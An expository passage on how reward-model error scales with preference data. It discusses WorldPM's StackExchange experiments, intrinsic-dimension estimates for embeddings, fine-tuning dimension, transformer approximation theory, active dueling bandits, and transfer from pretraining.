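In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had enough data to double the training set many times. They formed about 15 million pairs from answers on the question-and-answer site StackExchange, counting the answer with more net votes as preferred, and trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources, and the results differed sharply by type of test.

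| Type of test | How the loss changed with more training data |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers | Fell as a power law for all model sizes |
| Questions with checkable answers | Fell consistently for the 72-billion model; the smallest model failed on every test |
| Subjective preferences of people or of GPT-4 | Levelled off early or rose |

The first two types have clear right answers, so their loss floor is close to zero and a power law is easy to see. The subjective tests have a higher floor, but a floor alone can't make the loss rise. Wang and colleagues suspect that conflicting tastes caused the rise. With more training, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the test labels favoured long, richly formatted answers. On this account, the models approached the target reward r° of StackExchange voters, which differs from that of the test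 annotators. The predicted rates describe the error on the distribution that supplied the comparisons, so a rising loss on another population's choices doesn't refute them.

On StackExchange data itself, the models did keep improving. They used every pair only once, so their training loss was always measured on pairs they hadn't yet learned from. It fell in proportion to the logarithm of n, apart from a sudden drop in the largest model at about 12.6 million pairs, which none of the rates predicts. When the preferred answer was the longer one, accuracy was 82% very early in training and stayed about the same, but when it was the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly. A single exponent doesn't show that the model learns an easy rule at once but needs millions of pairs to learn the exceptions.

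Two other scaling studies don't provide the missing exponent. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) fits power laws in the number of parameters and the amount of computation, with R² values of about 0.99. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) rates checkpoints by Elo, a rescaled Bradley-Terry score in which a 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance of winning. Elo ratings measure how often a checkpoint wins, not how accurate a reward model's scores are, and ratings from different sets of contestants can't be subtracted from one another.

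### How many dimensions do embeddings have?

Another approach is to measure the intrinsic dimension d of embeddings and calculate the exponent it implies. Most estimators use distances between neighbouring points. On a d-dimensional surface with evenly spread points, the number of points within a distance ρ grows as ρ^d. The second-nearest neighbour of a point is therefore more than t times as far away as the nearest with probability t^(−d), so the logarithm of the ratio of the two distances averages 1/d. The TwoNN estimate of d, described in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), is one divided by the measured average of this logarithm. The second neighbour is typically about 10% further away than the first in ten dimensions and about 1% further in a hundred.

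The older Levina-Bickel estimator uses more neighbours. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) applies it with five neighbours per word and finds about 10 to 30 dimensions in three widely used sets of 300-coordinate word embeddings. Estimates can be larger for the tables in which language models store one vector per token (a word or part of a word). *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) cites estimates of 25 for the Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 122 for the one with 12 billion. For GPT-2, it cites separate estimates for each token, with a median of 389.

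| Embeddings | Estimated d | Exponent if β = 2 | Data needed to halve the error, β = 2 | Data needed to halve the error, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 10 to 30 | 0.29 to 0.12 | 11 to 360 times | 2.8 to 5.7 times |
| Pythia, 410 million | 25 | 0.14 | 150 times | 4.8 times |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 122 | 0.03 | 3 billion times | 140 times |
| GPT-2, median token | 389 | 0.01 | 4 × 10^29 times | 1.4 million times |

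Some of these exponents are useful and others are too small to be useful. They depend as much on the smoothness β, which is unknown, as on the dimension d. With d = 122, a reward would need β of about 24 to reach the exponent of 2/7 used in earlier examples.

Part of the spread comes from the methods. A few points near the centre of the data can be among the nearest neighbours of many others, which distorts the distances. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* identifies a hub of unusually short vectors that raises the estimates. The method of averaging also matters. For GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have a local dimension of 2 or less and a quarter have 531 or more. The ordinary average of 2 and 531 is about 266. Averaging their inverses and inverting the result, as in a method that *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) describes,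 gives about 4. For reward models, the inverse average predicts that error will fall too fast, because error shrinks most slowly where the dimension is high, and those regions eventually account for most of the total error.

Estimates also depend on scale. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses the GRIDE estimator, which compares more distant neighbours, and repeats it over a range of neighbourhood sizes because no single size is reliable. *Less is More* (2025) finds that local estimates for tokens in context depend on the neighbourhood and the sample size, though they are stable within reasonable settings. In very high dimensions, there may be no close neighbours to measure. If 10,000 points are spread evenly through a 100-dimensional cube, each has a cell with sides 0.91 times as long as the cube's.

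The larger problem is that these studies measure different embeddings from those a reward model uses. A typical reward model computes its score from the last layer's vector at the end of the response. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* finds that the dimension peaks in the middle layers of all six models it examines, so an estimate for one layer can't be applied to another. A table of token vectors differs even more from the embeddings of complete prompts and responses. The relevant measurement would use the final vectors for a real preference data set, at distances comparable to the size of the cells that the data can resolve.

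### Trainable directions are a different kind of dimension

Li and colleagues support their assumption of low dimension partly with 2020 work by Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, who use "intrinsic dimension" in another sense. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained model by moving its weights only along m random directions, and they define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest m that achieves 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For one model and task, about 200 directions were enough.

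This number counts adjustable coefficients, so it corresponds to W in the parametric rate, not d. If 200 coefficients were enough to represent the true reward, the squared error would be roughly 2W/n, or 0.05 with 8,000 comparisons, and would halve whenever the data doubled. Using 200 as d, with β = 2, would instead give an exponent of 0.02. W can also be smaller than d. A reward that depends on one known weighted sum of 2,048 coordinates has a single coefficient to learn, even if the inputs fill all 2,048 dimensions.

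Small fine-tuning dimensions are evidence that pretraining makes the reward simple. A simple reward and a low-dimensional data manifold are separate reasons for fast learning. A small fine-tuning dimension doesn't guarantee the parametric rate, because reaching 90% of full performance still leaves an approximation error that more comparisons can't remove.

### Transformers and the optimisation gap

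The theorems cover feedforward networks, but current reward models are transformers, in which each token's representation can depend on those of other tokens. In 2024, Havrilla and Liao extended the manifold argument to transformers, proving that the error for data on a low-dimensional manifold falls as a power of the sample size, with an exponent that depends on d rather than D. They reported that the theory closely matched the losses of language models trained on text. Those models were trained to predict the next token, so they received a training signal at every position, whereas a comparison gives one bit for two whole responses. The match therefore makes a power law for reward models more plausible but doesn't confirm its exponent.

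The networks are also far larger than the bounds allow. The smallest reward model of Aouad and colleagues has 2,000 weights for each of its 300,000 comparisons, and they trained every weight. Covering arguments that count weights give no useful guarantee at this size.

Another gap is that the theorems assume training finds a network with the highest likelihood, or very close to it. In the largest experiments, each comparison is used only once, so the number of comparisons also determines how long the network trains. Aouad and colleagues used 600 comparisons per weight update, so their smallest data set allowed one update and their largest 500. Some of the improvement they attribute to more data may come from more training. They could check this by training longer on the small data sets. Wang and colleagues used batches of 10,000 pairs, so their 15 million pairs gave about 1,500 updates.

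*Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Verma, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks trained by gradient descent when an algorithm chooses each pair based on earlier answers. The algorithm picks a prompt for which the network's predictions are uncertain, then compares the response that has the highest fitted reward with another that might be better. The paper's bound on the worst regret over all prompts is of order √(d̃/n), where d̃ is an effective dimension computed from the network's gradients.

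The guarantee requires an extremely wide network. One error term grows as n^(4/3) and shrinks only as the sixth root of the width, so keeping it constant requires a width of order n⁸, or about 10^24 units for 1,000 comparisons. A network this wide hardly changes its internal features during training and acts almost like a linear model on random features. The proof's dependence on n also comes from assuming that the chosen pairs cover every direction in the space of weights. But n comparisons can cover at most n directions, far fewer than such a network has, so this step doesn't show that the regret shrinks.

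### Dependent pairs and pretrained features

The pairs in real data sets are rarely independent. Aouad and colleagues' smallest data set has 600 comparisons but only two prompts, and they enlarged it by adding prompts. Its growth curve therefore reflects the variety of prompts as well as the number of comparisons, and 300 more pairs for an old prompt might help much less than 300 for a new one. In StackExchange data, one vote total can affect several pairs. Developers also often build pairs by best-of-N sampling, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* shows that this changes the reward the model learns.

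Pretraining probably makes the largest difference. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on three human preference data sets, with and without first training it on StackExchange votes. On a reasoning test, the extra training raised accuracy from 88.0% to 96.4% with about 7,000 human preference pairs, from 92.4% to 95.4% with 100,000, and from 95.9% to 96.8% with 800,000. The data sets differ in more than size, but the pattern fits the idea that cheap comparisons, such as those from votes, can supply features that a small human data set can't.

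They also trained one model on 800,000 pairs from all of StackExchange and another on pairs from its mathematics board alone. The mathematics model agreed with human preferences in general chats 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the model trained on all of StackExchange, and it scored only one to two percentage points lower on two broader tests. If a network had to learn the reward separately in each small cell of the input space, as in the worst case behind the minimax rate, comparisons of mathematical answers would give it almost no information about chats. The transfer suggests that pretrained models already represent qualities common to good answers in many fields, although some of the transfer may come from simple cues such as length.
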